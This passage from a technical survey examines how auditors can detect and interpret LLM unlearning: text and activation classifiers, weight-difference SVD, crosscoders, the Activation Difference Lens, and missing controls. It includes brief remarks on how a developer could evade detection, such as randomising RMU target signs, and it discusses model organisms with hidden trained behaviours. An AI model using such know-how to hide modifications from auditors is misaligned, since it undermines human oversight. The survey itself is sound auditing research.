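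Chen and colleagues made four chat models, Zephyr-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Yi-34B, unlearn the WMDP subjects, once with RMU and once with NPO. They then asked an unlearned model and its original the same questions and trained a text classifier to identify which model wrote each answer. They trained it on answers to 2,900 questions from WMDP and 2,900 from MMLU. They tested it on answers to 355 new questions from each of these sets and 355 from UltraChat, a collection of everyday chat prompts not used in training. Both models answered every question, so each of the three test sets has 710 answers, and guessing would be right about half the time.

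These are the accuracies after RMU, in per cent. The last column is for a classifier that used activations instead of text:

| Model | WMDP, text | MMLU, text | UltraChat, text | MMLU, activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 90.6 | 53.7 | 50.1 | 98.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93.2 | 78.9 | 67.6 | 99.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 95.1 | 76.9 | 65.1 | 98.3 |
| Yi-34B | 94.4 | 95.8 | 87.5 | 99.9 |

After NPO, the text classifiers were right between 98.9% and 100% of the time for every model and every set of questions.

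Answers to WMDP questions often reveal RMU because many of the unlearned models' answers are gibberish. On MMLU, the result for Zephyr is barely distinguishable from chance, since a classifier guessing at random on 710 answers would score between 46% and 54% about 95% of the time. A better classifier might still find a trace in Zephyr's text. For Yi-34B on UltraChat, three older text encoders reached only 60% to 69%, compared with 87.5% for the main one.

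Chen and colleagues conclude that RMU leaves clearer traces in larger models. But the four models come from different families and were unlearned with different RMU settings. RMU changed layers 5 to 7 in Zephyr and Llama but 13 to 15 in Yi, and the scaling constant $c$ ranged from 6.5 for Zephyr to 460 for Qwen. Unlearning was also slightly easier to detect on MMLU in the 8-billion-parameter Llama than in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen. Isolating the effect of size would require testing models of several sizes from one family.

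The classifiers judge single answers, but an inspector can ask many questions. If a classifier judges about 68% of answers correctly, as it did for Llama on UltraChat, a majority vote over 101 answers would identify the model more than 99.9% of the time, provided that the errors were independent and equally common for both models. Another test in the paper suggests that errors are not independent when the question stays the same. Chen and colleagues generated five answers to each question and counted a success if the classifier judged any of them correctly. Independent errors would have raised the success rate from about 68% to over 99%, but it rose only to 74.6%. The classifier must often make the same mistake on every answer to a given question, so an inspector would learn more from asking new questions than from repeating old ones.

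The signs of unlearning also seem to differ between answers about hazardous subjects and answers about other subjects. Classifiers trained only on WMDP answers were right 92% to 97% of the time on new WMDP questions, but only 52% to 61% of the time on MMLU. For Yi-34B, a classifier trained only on MMLU answers was right 99% of the time on MMLU and 69% on WMDP. An inspector who doesn't know what the developer removed may therefore get little help from a detector trained on another subject.

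The two unlearning methods also leave different signs. On WMDP questions, RMU raised the entropy (a measure of uncertainty) of Zephyr's next-token predictions from 1.96 to 3.88. NPO lowered it to 0.001, which means the model put almost all the probability on one token.

A useful detector must also recognise unmodified models. In a harder test, the classifier had to choose among eight labels, one for each of the four models with and without RMU. It correctly labelled only 25% of the original Zephyr's answers to MMLU questions, and most of its errors on Zephyr confused the original and RMU versions. An inspector who relied on it would often wrongly accuse developers of modifying their models.

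All these classifiers were tested on the same models they were trained on. Anyone with labelled answers from both versions already knows which is which, so a detector is mainly useful if it also works on models it wasn't trained on. When Chen and colleagues tried detectors on other model families, accuracy fell to 75% in some cases, and a detector trained on Llama scored only 49% to 58%, close to guessing. Transfer is even harder for detectors that use activations, because the amount of activation data varies between models. An answer from Zephyr gave 409,600 numbers and one from Llama gave 512,000, so the researchers had to compress or pad them before one detector could process both.

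### Spectral fingerprints

A detector that reads activations is far more accurate than one that reads text when tested on the model it was trained on. A small neural network given the activations from just before the final scores recognised RMU more than 98% of the time on all three sets of questions, including for Zephyr on MMLU, where the text had been almost useless.

To find out where in the network the difference lies, Chen and colleagues used singular value decomposition (SVD), which breaks a matrix into components ranked by size. They had each model write 100-token answers to 3,000 MMLU questions and recorded the activations at a chosen layer. Let $A$ be the matrix with one row per token, after subtracting the average activation. The decomposition is

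$$A=\sum_i \sigma_i\,p_i\,v_i^{\top},\qquad \sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots\ge 0$$

The vectors $v_i$, called right singular vectors, are unit-length directions in the space of activations, each at right angles to the others. The activations vary most along $v_1$, and $v_2$ is the direction of greatest variation among those at right angles to $v_1$. Multiplying an activation by $v_1$ gives its position along that direction, so a researcher can plot thousands of activations on a single line. Chen and colleagues call a shift along this line between the original model's activations and the unlearned model's a *spectral fingerprint*.

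NPO left a clear fingerprint at the last layer of all four models. RMU left none there but did leave one in the layers it modified. The shift was slight at layer 7 of Zephyr, clearer at layer 7 of Llama, and strongest in Yi, especially at layers 13 and 14. This fits the text results, where unlearning was hardest to detect in Zephyr and easiest in Yi. However, Chen and colleagues knew which layers RMU had changed, and looked at several parts of those layers and up to three singular vectors. An inspector without that knowledge would have to search the whole network and would be more likely to find a shift by chance.

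It may seem odd that the last layer shows no RMU fingerprint along $v_1$ when a classifier using the same layer is almost always right. But the variation along $v_1$ probably reflects ordinary differences in topic and grammar, which can hide a small shift. The same shift may be obvious in a direction where activations hardly vary. Suppose that unlearning moves the average activation by a distance $\delta$ along some direction, and that activations along it follow a normal curve with standard deviation $s$ in both models. The best rule puts the cut-off halfway between the two averages, and its accuracy is

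$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta}{2s}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. To be right 98.6% of the time about single tokens, the classifier needs a shift of 4.4 standard deviations. If it averages over 100 independent tokens, the spread shrinks tenfold and a shift of 0.44 is enough. Tokens in the same answer aren't independent, so the real requirement is somewhere in between. Still, near-perfect detection doesn't require a large change to the network, and harmless further training might well produce a shift of that size.

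The detector may also have benefited from differences between the models' answers. Each model's activations came from its own answers, so they reflected both what the model wrote and how it processed the words. Running the same text through both models would separate the two effects.

Chen and colleagues also used supervised UMAP to map the last layer in two dimensions, where the original and RMU activations form separate clusters. But supervised UMAP uses the labels to draw the map, so it would tend to separate the groups anyway. The classifier's accuracy on new questions is stronger evidence.

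### Directions in the weight difference

An inspector who has both sets of weights can detect a modification without a classifier, by subtracting one set from the other and checking whether the result is nonzero. Finding out what the change does is harder. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) describes a method for this that doesn't require the fine-tuning data.

A linear layer multiplies its input $a$ by a weight matrix $W$. If $\Delta W$ is the modified matrix minus the original, then the two versions of the layer give outputs that differ by $\Delta W\,a$. Applying SVD to $\Delta W$ gives

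$$\Delta W\,a=\sum_i \sigma_i\,(v_i\cdot a)\,u_i$$

Fine-tuning therefore makes the layer add a vector in direction $u_i$ whenever its input resembles $v_i$, and the components with the largest $\sigma_i$ can add the most.

Zhong and Raghunathan give a simple case in which a single component accounts for the whole change. Suppose that training uses the same input $v$ at every step. The loss depends on $W$ only through the output $Wv$, so if $g_t$ is the gradient with respect to that output at step $t$, the gradient with respect to $W$ is $g_t v^{\top}$. After $T$ steps of size $\eta$, the total change is

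$$\Delta W=-\eta\left(\sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t\right)v^{\top}$$

This matrix has only one non-zero singular value. Real fine-tuning uses many inputs, but the more alike they are, the more of the change should lie in a few components.

The method takes the top 20 vectors $u_i$ from each of two weight matrices in every layer. It then runs the modified model on ordinary conversations and records the highest and lowest cosine similarity between the activations and each vector. Later, it flags any conversation in which a token's similarity falls outside the recorded range, and widens the range to include the new value.

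With many vectors to monitor, some false alarms are unavoidable. After $n-1$ ordinary conversations, a new one of the same kind has a probability of $2/n$ of setting a new high or low for any one vector. For $t$ vectors, the probability of a false alarm is at most about $2t/n$. In a 32-layer model, the method skips the last three layers and monitors 1,160 vectors. With 27,000 conversations on record, the upper bound is about 8.6%. The actual rates were much lower, partly because the method allows a small margin around each range.

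Zhong and Raghunathan tested three published models, leaving the forgotten subject out of the ordinary conversations:

| Model | Forgotten content | Queries on it flagged | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHP (Llama 2 7B) | Harry Potter | 91.0% | 1.8% |
| Zephyr-7B after RMU | Hazardous biology and cybersecurity | 36.2% | 0.7% |
| Circuit Breaker (Llama 3 8B) | Harmful content | 95.4% | 0.9% |

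WHP learned false facts about Harry Potter in place of the real ones. Circuit Breaker's training redirects its activations when it handles harmful content, much as RMU does. The figure for Zephyr is low compared with the 91% that Chen and colleagues achieved with text, but their classifier learned from thousands of labelled answers, while Zhong and Raghunathan used none. Zhong and Raghunathan also recovered some of the erased abilities, more successfully in some models than in others.

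These rates are for individual queries to models the researchers already knew had undergone unlearning. An inspector may not know what to ask about, so Zhong and Raghunathan also tried an open-ended search. For each vector, they collected the conversations with the highest and lowest similarity to it and looked for recurring subjects. For WHP, 1.8% of these conversations mentioned Harry Potter, versus 0.1% or less for the five other models compared. For Zephyr after RMU, 0.6% contained the word "virus", versus about 0.2% for three ordinary chat models.

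But "cooking" appeared in 1.5% of the RMU model's conversations and 0.4% to 0.8% of the ordinary models' conversations. An inspector with no other information might have suspected that the developer had removed recipes. Zhong and Raghunathan warn against reading much into these numbers because they used fewer conversations for the unlearned models than for the ordinary ones.

Instruction tuning, which turns a pretrained model into a chat assistant, also leaves interpretable directions in the weight difference. Zhong and Raghunathan found 26 directions related to emoji in Qwen 2.5 7B, compared with one or two in each of the other instruction-tuned models they examined. On 50 prompts where emoji would be suitable, Qwen used them in half its replies, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. An interpretable direction is therefore evidence of fine-tuning, but not necessarily of unlearning.

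### Crosscoders

Comparing the insides of two models to see what has changed is known as model diffing. Kassem, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving Your MNEME*, use it to predict which other subjects a model gets worse at after unlearning. Their tool is a crosscoder, a small network that learns a shared vocabulary of features for both models. It reads the two models' activations for the same token, $a_O$ from the original and $a_U$ from the unlearned model, and turns them into a single list $z$ in which nearly all entries are zero. Two separate matrices then reconstruct the activations from that list:

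$$z=\mathrm{TopK}\big(\Psi([a_O;a_U])\big),\qquad \hat a_O=zD_O,\qquad \hat a_U=zD_U$$

Training adjusts the encoder $\Psi$ and the matrices $D_O$ and $D_U$ to make the reconstructions as accurate as possible. TopK keeps only the strongest entries of $z$. Each entry is a feature, which ideally responds to one recognisable thing, such as text about statistical significance. Each feature has one row in $D_O$ and another in $D_U$. If its row in $D_O$ is long and its row in $D_U$ is close to zero, the original model uses the feature and the unlearned model hardly uses it.

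Kassem and colleagues applied RMU to Llama 3.2 3B, Zephyr-7B and Llama 3 8B. For each model, they trained a crosscoder with around 100,000 features on 200 million tokens of general text. A larger language model then described each feature and assigned it to a subject. They compared the subjects whose features had changed with the MMLU subjects in which the unlearned model's scores had fallen. The two matched with an accuracy of 96%, 98% and 92% for the three models, against 47% for choosing subjects at random.

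These figures are hard to interpret because the paper reports only accuracy for this test, not how often the method flagged a subject whose scores had not fallen. With 100,000 features, some will change in almost any subject, so a method that flags most subjects could catch nearly all those whose scores fell. Kassem and colleagues also describe their results as correlational, since they ran no experiments to test whether the changed features caused the lower scores.

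A crosscoder trained on the original and unlearned models can give an inspector a readable list of what has changed. But if a virology feature appears in the original and not in the unlearned model, the unlearning may have worked, because a clean model might lack the feature too. Training a crosscoder on the unlearned model and a clean one would be more useful for verification, since features used by only one of them would show how the unlearned model differs from a clean one.

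### What the missing controls would show

All three studies use the original model as their reference, and a clean model would differ from that too. Chen and colleagues call retraining the gold standard, but they never tested their classifiers on a retrained model. The classifiers have only two labels for each model, original and unlearned, so a clean model would have to get one of them, and the paper doesn't show which.

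If the clean model is trained from a new seed, its internal coordinates would differ from the original's, as in the *RULER* experiments, so a classifier should easily distinguish the two models by their activations. The classifier could therefore reach the same near-perfect accuracy on a model perfectly unlearned by retraining as it does on one unlearned with RMU. This means a high score in this test can't count against the claim that a model is clean.

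It is harder to predict whether a classifier could tell a clean model from the original by its text. On WMDP questions, a clean model would make mistakes that the original doesn't, and a classifier could learn to recognise them. On MMLU, the answers might be much harder to tell apart, but two separately trained models could still phrase their answers differently. Pretraining a clean Yi-34B to find out would be very expensive, but a researcher could start with O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models or clean models for TOFU.

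A control that takes fewer resources is to fine-tune the original model on harmless text, such as new encyclopedia articles, changing the same layers by about the same amount as RMU did. If the detector labels the resulting model as unlearned, it is responding to recent training of any kind. A researcher could also use RMU to remove a harmless subject, such as gardening, to test whether the detector responds to RMU in general or only to the removal of hazardous knowledge.

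Chen and colleagues include no harmless fine-tune or retrained model in the main text or appendices, and they report no repeated unlearning runs with different seeds. A classifier trained on one RMU run may have learned to recognise that run's random target vector, and might fail on a run with a different vector. A researcher could check this by training the classifier on several unlearned models and testing it on others made from new seeds.

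Zhong and Raghunathan compare their unlearned models with ordinary chat models, but the chat models have different base models and were fine-tuned much more extensively. Kassem and colleagues study a harmless fine-tune on Alpaca, a set of general instructions. However, they use a different model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, and measure how well their method finds features linked to unsafe behaviour, so the result can't serve as a baseline for their unlearning experiments.

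NPO needs a control for damage as well. These are the MMLU scores of the models that Chen and colleagues tested, in per cent:

| Model | Original | After RMU | After NPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 58.5 | 57.5 | 48.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.4 | 59.6 | 54.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 77.6 | 76.2 | 72.1 |
| Yi-34B | 72.4 | 70.6 | 41.5 |

The written answers were worse than one would expect from these scores. When asked a multiple-choice question about public health, Yi-34B after NPO produced a string of reserved placeholder tokens that should never appear in an answer. Across MMLU, its answers shared almost no words with the original model's (a ROUGE score of 0.016, compared with 0.249 after RMU). A classifier can separate such output from normal text without any information about unlearning. Gibberish in reply to ordinary questions is good evidence that a model isn't clean, but an inspector can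 see it without a classifier.

A researcher could test whether the detector responds to NPO or only to damage by adding random noise to the original's weights until its MMLU score falls by the same amount, then checking which label the detector gives it. A less damaging version of NPO would also be a fairer test. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments on TOFU, the model still wrote fluent sentences after NPO with a retain loss, so the near-perfect detection rates may depend on how Chen and colleagues applied the method. They ran it for 140 steps on every model, with learning rates that differed by a factor of ten.

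## Why fine-tuning on narrow data leaves a readable trace

A control with harmless fine-tuning matters because training on one narrow subject can change how a model processes text about everything else. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* using model organisms, which are models that researchers train to have a known unusual property so they can study or detect it. One was trained on 40,000 invented documents containing false cake-baking tips. When it processed the opening words of unrelated web pages, its activations shifted in a direction that could be decoded into words like "Culinary". Unlearning is also fine-tuning on narrow data, so it might leave a similar trace.

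### The Activation Difference Lens

An activation difference is the activation of a fine-tuned model minus that of its base model, the one it started from, on the same text. For text $x$ and token position $j$, it is

$$\delta_j(x)=h^{\text{ft}}_j(x)-h^{\text{base}}_j(x)$$

Minder and colleagues' method, the Activation Difference Lens, records these differences at the middle layer for the first five tokens of 10,000 web texts. It then averages them over the texts at each position, giving five vectors $\bar\delta_j$. Averaging over 10,000 texts shrinks the random variation between them by a factor of 100, so a shift much smaller than that variation can stand out.

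The researcher then translates the vectors into words, mainly with a method called Patchscope. The researcher gives the model a prompt that repeats words in pairs, such as "man → man" and "hello → hello", and ends with a question mark. The researcher replaces the activation at the question mark with $\bar\delta_j$, and the model tends to continue the pattern with a word that the vector represents. Because the words in the prompt affect the result, Minder and colleagues used three such prompts and kept only words that ranked high for all three.

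They also used the vectors for steering, which means adding $\bar\delta_j$ to the activation at every token while the fine-tuned model answers ordinary requests. With steering, a model that had learned a preference for cats was asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist and wrote about cat-themed coffee. A steered model trained on risky financial advice answered the same request with tips on high-growth stocks.

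Both steps rescale the vector. Minder and colleagues first give it the length of a typical activation. A language model then selects the multiplier that produces the most coherent list of words or, for steering, the largest multiplier that still leaves the text coherent. The readings therefore depend much more on the direction of the shift than on its original size, so a readable trace may come from a small shift.

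### What an agent can learn from the readings

Minder and colleagues tested 33 model organisms, built on seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned one of five false claims from invented documents. Six had been trained on harmful medical, financial or sports advice, which also made them behave badly on other subjects. Six played a game in which they gave hints about a secret word, and one was the cat lover, which had acquired its preference from number sequences. At the best of the five positions, 20% to 80% of Patchscope's 20 highest-ranked words were relevant to the training data.

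To find out whether the readings were useful, Minder and colleagues gave them to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to describe what the model had trained on. The agent could also send a limited number of prompts to both the fine-tuned model and its base. Other agents had only the prompts and some ordinary answers. A second language model graded each description from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 generally required the broad subject, such as cake baking, and higher grades required details. The table gives the percentage of organisms on which each agent reached a grade, with results for a weaker agent, GPT-5 Chat, from a single run:

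| Information | Prompts allowed | GPT-5, grade 2 or more | GPT-5, grade 4 or more | GPT-5 Chat, grade 2 or more | GPT-5 Chat, grade 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readings | 5 | 91 | 30 | 97 | 60 |
| Readings | 0 | 82 | 24 | 94 | 39 |
| No readings | 50 | 39 | 1 | 12 | 6 |

The agent identified the broad objective 91% of the time, but it got most of the details right much less often. The organisms are also less varied than one might expect from their number, because 20 of them came from one training recipe. An inspector would also need a false-alarm rate, found by testing how often the agent names a subject for a model with no narrow training.

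The trace was also robust to changes in the base model and the training method. For five false claims in two models, Minder and colleagues replaced the base model with an earlier version that had not yet had chat training. The difference then also included the effects of chat training, but the agent did about as well as before. Most of the organisms were trained with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices added to them. Training all the weights instead made the trace slightly stronger. In the smallest Gemma model, the relevant words then appeared in the fine-tuned model's activations even without subtracting the base model's.

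### A constant shift as overfitting

Minder and colleagues suggest the trace is a form of overfitting. Every document in the baking set has the same subject, so the model can lower its loss by always representing baking instead of inferring the subject from each text.

A simplified calculation shows why a shared theme matters. Suppose that training can only add the same shift, of size $b$, to every activation along one direction. For small shifts, the loss on the narrow data changes by about $-gb+\tfrac12hb^2$, where $g$ is the initial rate of improvement and $h$ is the curvature of the loss. If the documents have a common theme, they favour the same direction and $g$ is large, but if they have nothing in common, their preferences largely cancel. On unrelated text, pretraining has already made zero roughly the best value, so the shift raises the loss by about $\tfrac12kb^2$, where $k$ is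 the curvature there. If training includes $r$ unrelated texts for every narrow one, the total loss is lowest at

$$b=\frac{g}{h+rk}$$

With no unrelated text, the shift is $g/h$, and nothing in training counts the harm it does elsewhere.

Minder and colleagues tested the explanation by removing the shift from models that had learned false claims. They ran a fine-tuned model and its base on the same text. At the middle layer, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned activation that lies along $\bar\delta$ with the corresponding part of the base activation:

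$$\tilde h=P\,h^{\text{base}}+(I-P)\,h^{\text{ft}},\qquad P=\frac{\bar\delta\,\bar\delta^{\top}}{\|\bar\delta\|^2}$$

If the shift is overfitting, removing the shift should raise the loss on the training documents and lower the loss on ordinary web text. The procedure was repeated with 64 control directions, each the difference between two random activations of the base model.

The loss on the training documents rose in all three models tested, by much more than with the control directions. The loss on web text fell for Qwen and Llama but rose slightly for Gemma, about as much as with the controls. Minder and colleagues think that fine-tuning had moved Gemma's activations so far from the base model's that inserting base activations along any direction harmed performance somewhat. The control directions had larger effects in Gemma than in the other models, which supports this explanation.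 Still, only the results for Qwen and Llama support the claim that the shift harms performance on unrelated text.

Another experiment suggests that the trace involves more than a single shift. Minder and colleagues fine-tuned three models while removing the parts of the middle-layer activations that lay along the five average differences. Much of the trace remained, although this should have eliminated it if those directions were essential. The agent's grades, where lower meant a weaker trace, fell in only one of the models. The models presumably learned to use other directions for the same purpose.

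### Mixing in unrelated text

If this explanation is right, training on more varied texts should weaken the trace. Minder and colleagues kept the 40,000 documents about a false claim and added up to 80,000 ordinary web texts. Adding one web text for every ten documents weakened the readings considerably. With equal numbers of each, no agent's average grade was above 2. With two web texts per document, steering had barely more effect than in an ordinary model, though Patchscope still revealed some relevant words in Qwen.

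Mixing also weakened the models' belief in the false claims, most of all in Llama, where the trace disappeared at the lowest ratio. Training on fewer documents had a similar effect. For the models trained on harmful advice, mixing in ordinary conversations left more of the trace, and the agent with the readings still did better than an agent with 50 prompts and no readings. These models still behaved badly, so the trained behaviour can survive mixing.

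A trace may remain even when nobody can read it. When Minder and colleagues removed the average difference from models trained on two web texts for every narrow document, the loss on the narrow documents rose about half as much as in the unmixed models. The simplified calculation gives a similar figure. If $h=k$ and $r=2$, the shift shrinks to a third, and removing it raises the loss 5/9 as much as before. The calculation is less accurate for web text, where it predicts that removing the shift would still lower the loss slightly, but the loss rose slightly. Minder and colleagues suggest that the average difference in these models partly reflects the web text they trained on.

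Broad training leaves a much less readable trace. Minder and colleagues compared three chat models with their pretrained versions and found no clear trace of chat training, apart from seven Chinese phrases at one position in a Qwen model. But chat training covers so many subjects that it is unclear which words would count as relevant. Three models adapted to biomedical, food or satellite images fell between narrow fine-tuning and chat training. They had a faint trace that sometimes let the agent identify the subject.

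Chat training changes activations in ways that a more elaborate tool can interpret. *SAE on activation differences* describes training a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many separate features, on the differences between the activations of a base model and its chat version. The features helped explain what had changed. So the lack of a single readable average shift is not evidence that a model is unmodified.

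### Does the explanation carry over to unlearning?

Unlearning should leave this kind of trace if the texts in the forget set share a theme, the forget loss falls when the model shifts its activations in the same way on all of them, and the retain loss leaves some of that shift in place on unrelated text. How plausible these conditions are depends on the data and the method.

**The forget set has a theme.** This is clearest for WMDP, whose forget set is much narrower than its retain set. A biology-related shift could affect the forget loss a lot and the retain loss only a little.

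TOFU's forget set also has a theme, invented authors, but the retained items share it. A shift away from author biographies would make both the forgotten and the retained answers less likely, so the forget loss and the retain loss would pull in opposite directions and nearly cancel. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that, after unlearning on TOFU, fine-tuning on sentences with a similar structure brought back more of the forgotten answers than fine-tuning on text about the same topic. Any trace on TOFU may therefore reflect the question-and-answer format rather than any particular author.

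When one person asks a developer to delete their data, the theme is very narrow because every text concerns the same name. The theme weakens when the data covers many people. *Unlearning Under Imbalance* (2026), which studies models that take images as well as text, notes that the average activation of a forget set approaches the overall average as the set covers more identities. Although a single-person request has the strongest theme, the model has probably had the least training on its data, since the request may involve only a handful of documents. Minder and colleagues found that training on fewer documents weakened the trace.

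**The forget loss rewards a common shift in activations.** RMU's loss does this explicitly by pulling every forget-set token's activation towards the same vector $c\,u$. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* (Arditi and Chughtai, 2024) confirmed that this happens in Zephyr. From layer 8 onwards, the RMU model's activations on hazardous prompts differed sharply from the original model's and had larger norms.

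Gradient ascent and NPO have no target vector. By the reasoning above, if fine-tuning on biology papers shifts activations in one direction, gradient ascent on the same papers should at first shift them in the opposite direction. The Activation Difference Lens lists the words that $\bar\delta$ favours, so an inspector should also apply it to $-\bar\delta$, which may reveal the subject the model moved away from.

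However, the shift after gradient ascent may have little to do with the subject being unlearned. A model can make a text about virology less likely in many ways, including by becoming worse at writing in general, whereas it has few ways to make the text more likely, and most of them involve representing virology. Inferring the subject from the shift after gradient ascent is therefore the weakest step in the argument for these methods. Minder and colleagues' experiments don't test it, because all their models learned to produce something.

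**The retain loss leaves some of the shift in place.** In gradient difference, NPO and SimNPO, as Kim and colleagues describe them, the retain loss is the ordinary training loss on retained text. This mixes retained text into the fine-tuning, so it should weaken the trace in the same way if that text resembles the text the inspector uses. WMDP's retain set consists of Wikipedia articles, which are fairly similar to general web pages, so it should weaken the trace somewhat. TOFU's retain set is about authors and has much less effect, because neither the forget loss nor the retain loss measures what happens on a web page about football. For a single-person request, the result depends on which texts the developer retains.

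RMU's retain loss is stricter than mixing. Ordinary training on a retained text penalises a shift only if it makes the text less likely, whereas RMU penalises any movement away from the original activations. Suppose RMU could only add one constant shift $b$ to all activations. With $\bar h_f$ for the original model's average activation on the forget set, the loss would be lowest at

$$b=\frac{c\,u-\bar h_f}{1+\alpha}$$

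If $\alpha$ were 100, the model would move only 1% of the way to the target. A real network can do better by shifting its activations on hazardous text and leaving those on other text unchanged. Arditi and Chughtai describe the RMU model roughly as adding a large random vector in hazardous contexts and doing nothing elsewhere. If that were exactly true, the Activation Difference Lens would detect nothing on unrelated web pages.

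The shift is probably not exactly the same on all text. Detectors recognised RMU from activations on everyday prompts, although those activations came from each model's own answers. *PreUnlearn* (2026) found that damage from unlearning decreased with distance from the forget set but did not disappear. Other text tended to suffer more damage when its average representation was closer to that of the forget set, and this closeness was one of the best predictors of damage. This fits a shared shift that weakens on less related text. Even a small shift may be readable, because averaging removes much of the noise and rescaling restores the length. However, the results on mixing show that other small changes can eventually obscure the theme.

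*Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) points out that limiting how far the likelihood of forgotten text falls helps preserve performance on retained data, but also narrows the statistical gap between the original and the unlearned model. A developer who unlearns carefully may therefore leave auditors less evidence of the unlearning.

### An edit without a subject

Comparing the weights is enough to show that something changed, so an average activation difference is useful mainly if it indicates the kind of change or its subject.

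RMU's trace would probably indicate the kind of change only. If $c\,u$ is much longer than an ordinary activation, the average shift points mostly towards $u$, which is random and should translate into unrelated words. But the way RMU chooses $u$ could give the method away. According to *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), each entry of the vector is a random number between 0 and 1, before rescaling to length 1. All the entries are therefore positive. In a space with thousands of dimensions, any such vector has a cosine similarity of about 0.87 with the vector whose entries are all equal:

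$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[u_i]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[u_i^2]}}=\frac{1/2}{\sqrt{1/3}}\approx0.87$$

The expectations are for the entries before rescaling, and rescaling doesn't affect the cosine. An inspector could look for a shift in this direction without knowing which vector the developer drew, but a developer could easily avoid detection by allowing negative entries.

*Fantastic Directions and Where to Find Them* (duahaulaplanh, 2026), a write-up of an undergraduate thesis, applied RMU to a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. The average shifts on biology and cybersecurity prompts had a cosine similarity above 0.8 at many layers. The write-up attributes this to a mechanism shared by both subjects. But two RMU target vectors drawn separately already have a similarity of about 0.75, and using one vector for both subjects would bring that closer to 1. The similarity may therefore come mainly from the choice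 of targets. Under either explanation, the direction alone would be a poor guide to which of the two subjects the developer removed.

The subject may be easier to identify from the texts that trigger the shift. duahaulaplanh found that the RMU model built the direction from features related to the forgotten material, such as words about infectious diseases. Those features should be mostly inactive on unrelated web pages. An inspector would have to search for texts that produce an unusually large shift, much as Zhong and Raghunathan did with directions in the weights, instead of translating the average shift.

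Methods that train a model to refuse could leave a different trace. One of the methods in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) fine-tunes the model to answer forget-set questions with phrases like "I don't know", so all the training answers share the theme of not knowing. Here the model learns to produce something, as Minder and colleagues' organisms did, so their explanation applies more directly. The trace would most likely read as words of refusal or uncertainty, and the forget-set subject would appear only if the shift also reflects the questions.

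A trace that reveals what was unlearned would help an inspector check whether a developer removed virology knowledge from a model. If the developer was deleting someone's personal data on request, the same trace would be a privacy failure, because anyone with both models might learn whose data was deleted.

### An untested prediction

No published study appears to have applied the Activation Difference Lens to an unlearned model, so it is still only a prediction that unlearning leaves a readable trace. Arditi and Chughtai averaged activation differences for RMU, but they used hazardous prompts, whose subject they already knew. Kassem and colleagues compared RMU models with their originals on general text, but they used a crosscoder to find separate features and didn't test whether the average difference reveals what was removed.

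A crosscoder may also miss this kind of change. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) explains that standard crosscoders concentrate on frequent features that both models share, because small changes from narrow fine-tuning contribute little to the reconstruction error. It adds a term to the loss that makes the crosscoder also reconstruct the differences between the two models' activations. The new version was tested on ten narrowly fine-tuned models, none of which had undergone unlearning. It found features that affected the trained behaviour and performed as well as the Activation Difference Lens.

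A direct test could use ten subjects of similar breadth, such as virology, gardening and tax law. For each method, a researcher would make 20 models forget one subject each, with two models per subject trained from different seeds. For each model, an agent would see only the readings from unrelated web text and choose the forgotten subject from the ten. Random guessing would get two of the 20 right on average, and six or more right about 1% of the time.

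Two controls would help to explain a positive result. One is the original model fine-tuned on the retain set alone for the same number of steps, which shows the effect of further training in general. The other is a model that has unlearned a mixture of texts from all ten subjects. The trace should be much weaker in this second model if a shared theme causes it, but the same if it comes from general damage.

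The researcher could also vary the weight of the retain loss. If the retain loss works like mixing, the agent should do worse as the weight increases. For RMU, the researcher knows $u$ and can measure directly whether the average shift points towards $u$.

The middle layer may not be the best place to look. *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) traced most of the effect of several unlearning methods to the final layers, while RMU usually changes earlier ones. Minder and colleagues found that Patchscope and the simpler Logit Lens, which both translate activations into words, gave more relevant words in later layers, but that steering worked best in the middle. Testing at several depths would cover all these cases.

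TOFU would also allow a comparison with clean models, but an inspector could easily misread the result. A clean TOFU model is itself narrowly fine-tuned, on 180 or more invented authors. Compared with the pretrained model, the clean, original and unlearned models would probably all have a readable trace about authors. An inspector could count the unlearned model's trace as a failure of unlearning only if it differed from the traces in clean models by more than those traces differ from one another.

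## Whether a trace shows that the knowledge remains

Even a trace that no clean model would have is evidence only of what a developer did to a network, not of whether the network still holds the content the developer tried to remove. The models that O'Brien and colleagues released illustrate this because trace and knowledge vary separately in them. The researchers trained some models on unfiltered text and others on text without dual-use biology, then applied circuit breaking, which redirects a model's activations on harmful text, to some models of each kind.

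| Training | Trace of modification | Dual-use biology |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered text, then circuit breaking | Yes | Learned, then suppressed |
| Filtered text, then circuit breaking | Yes | Hardly learned |
| Unfiltered text only | No | Learned |
| Filtered text only | No | Hardly learned |

An inspector who compared activations on virology papers before and after circuit breaking should find a similar change in the first two models, although only the first contains much hidden knowledge. All four models would make a good test of the detectors researchers have built for unlearned models. If a detector responds equally to both circuit-broken models, it is detecting the modification rather than the knowledge.

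In the third case, anybody could find the knowledge by asking a few questions. Knowledge that leaves no obvious trace is more of a problem when it doesn't show in the outputs either. In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) trained speech-recognition networks on German and then switched them abruptly to French. After 4,000 training steps in French, a network predicted the next piece of a German sentence correctly 25.9% of the time, about as often as when the researchers scrambled the audio representation (25.4%). Its final accuracy in French was 93.6%, compared with 93.7% for a network trained only on French. Neither measure showed any remaining knowledge of German, but the network later relearned it unusually fast.

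### Why passing an output test is not enough

Mandal and Gottwald (2025), in *UNO*, give a formal definition of what an output test can establish. They call it behavioural suppression. For a sample $x$ that the model generates, a similarity measure and two small thresholds, it requires

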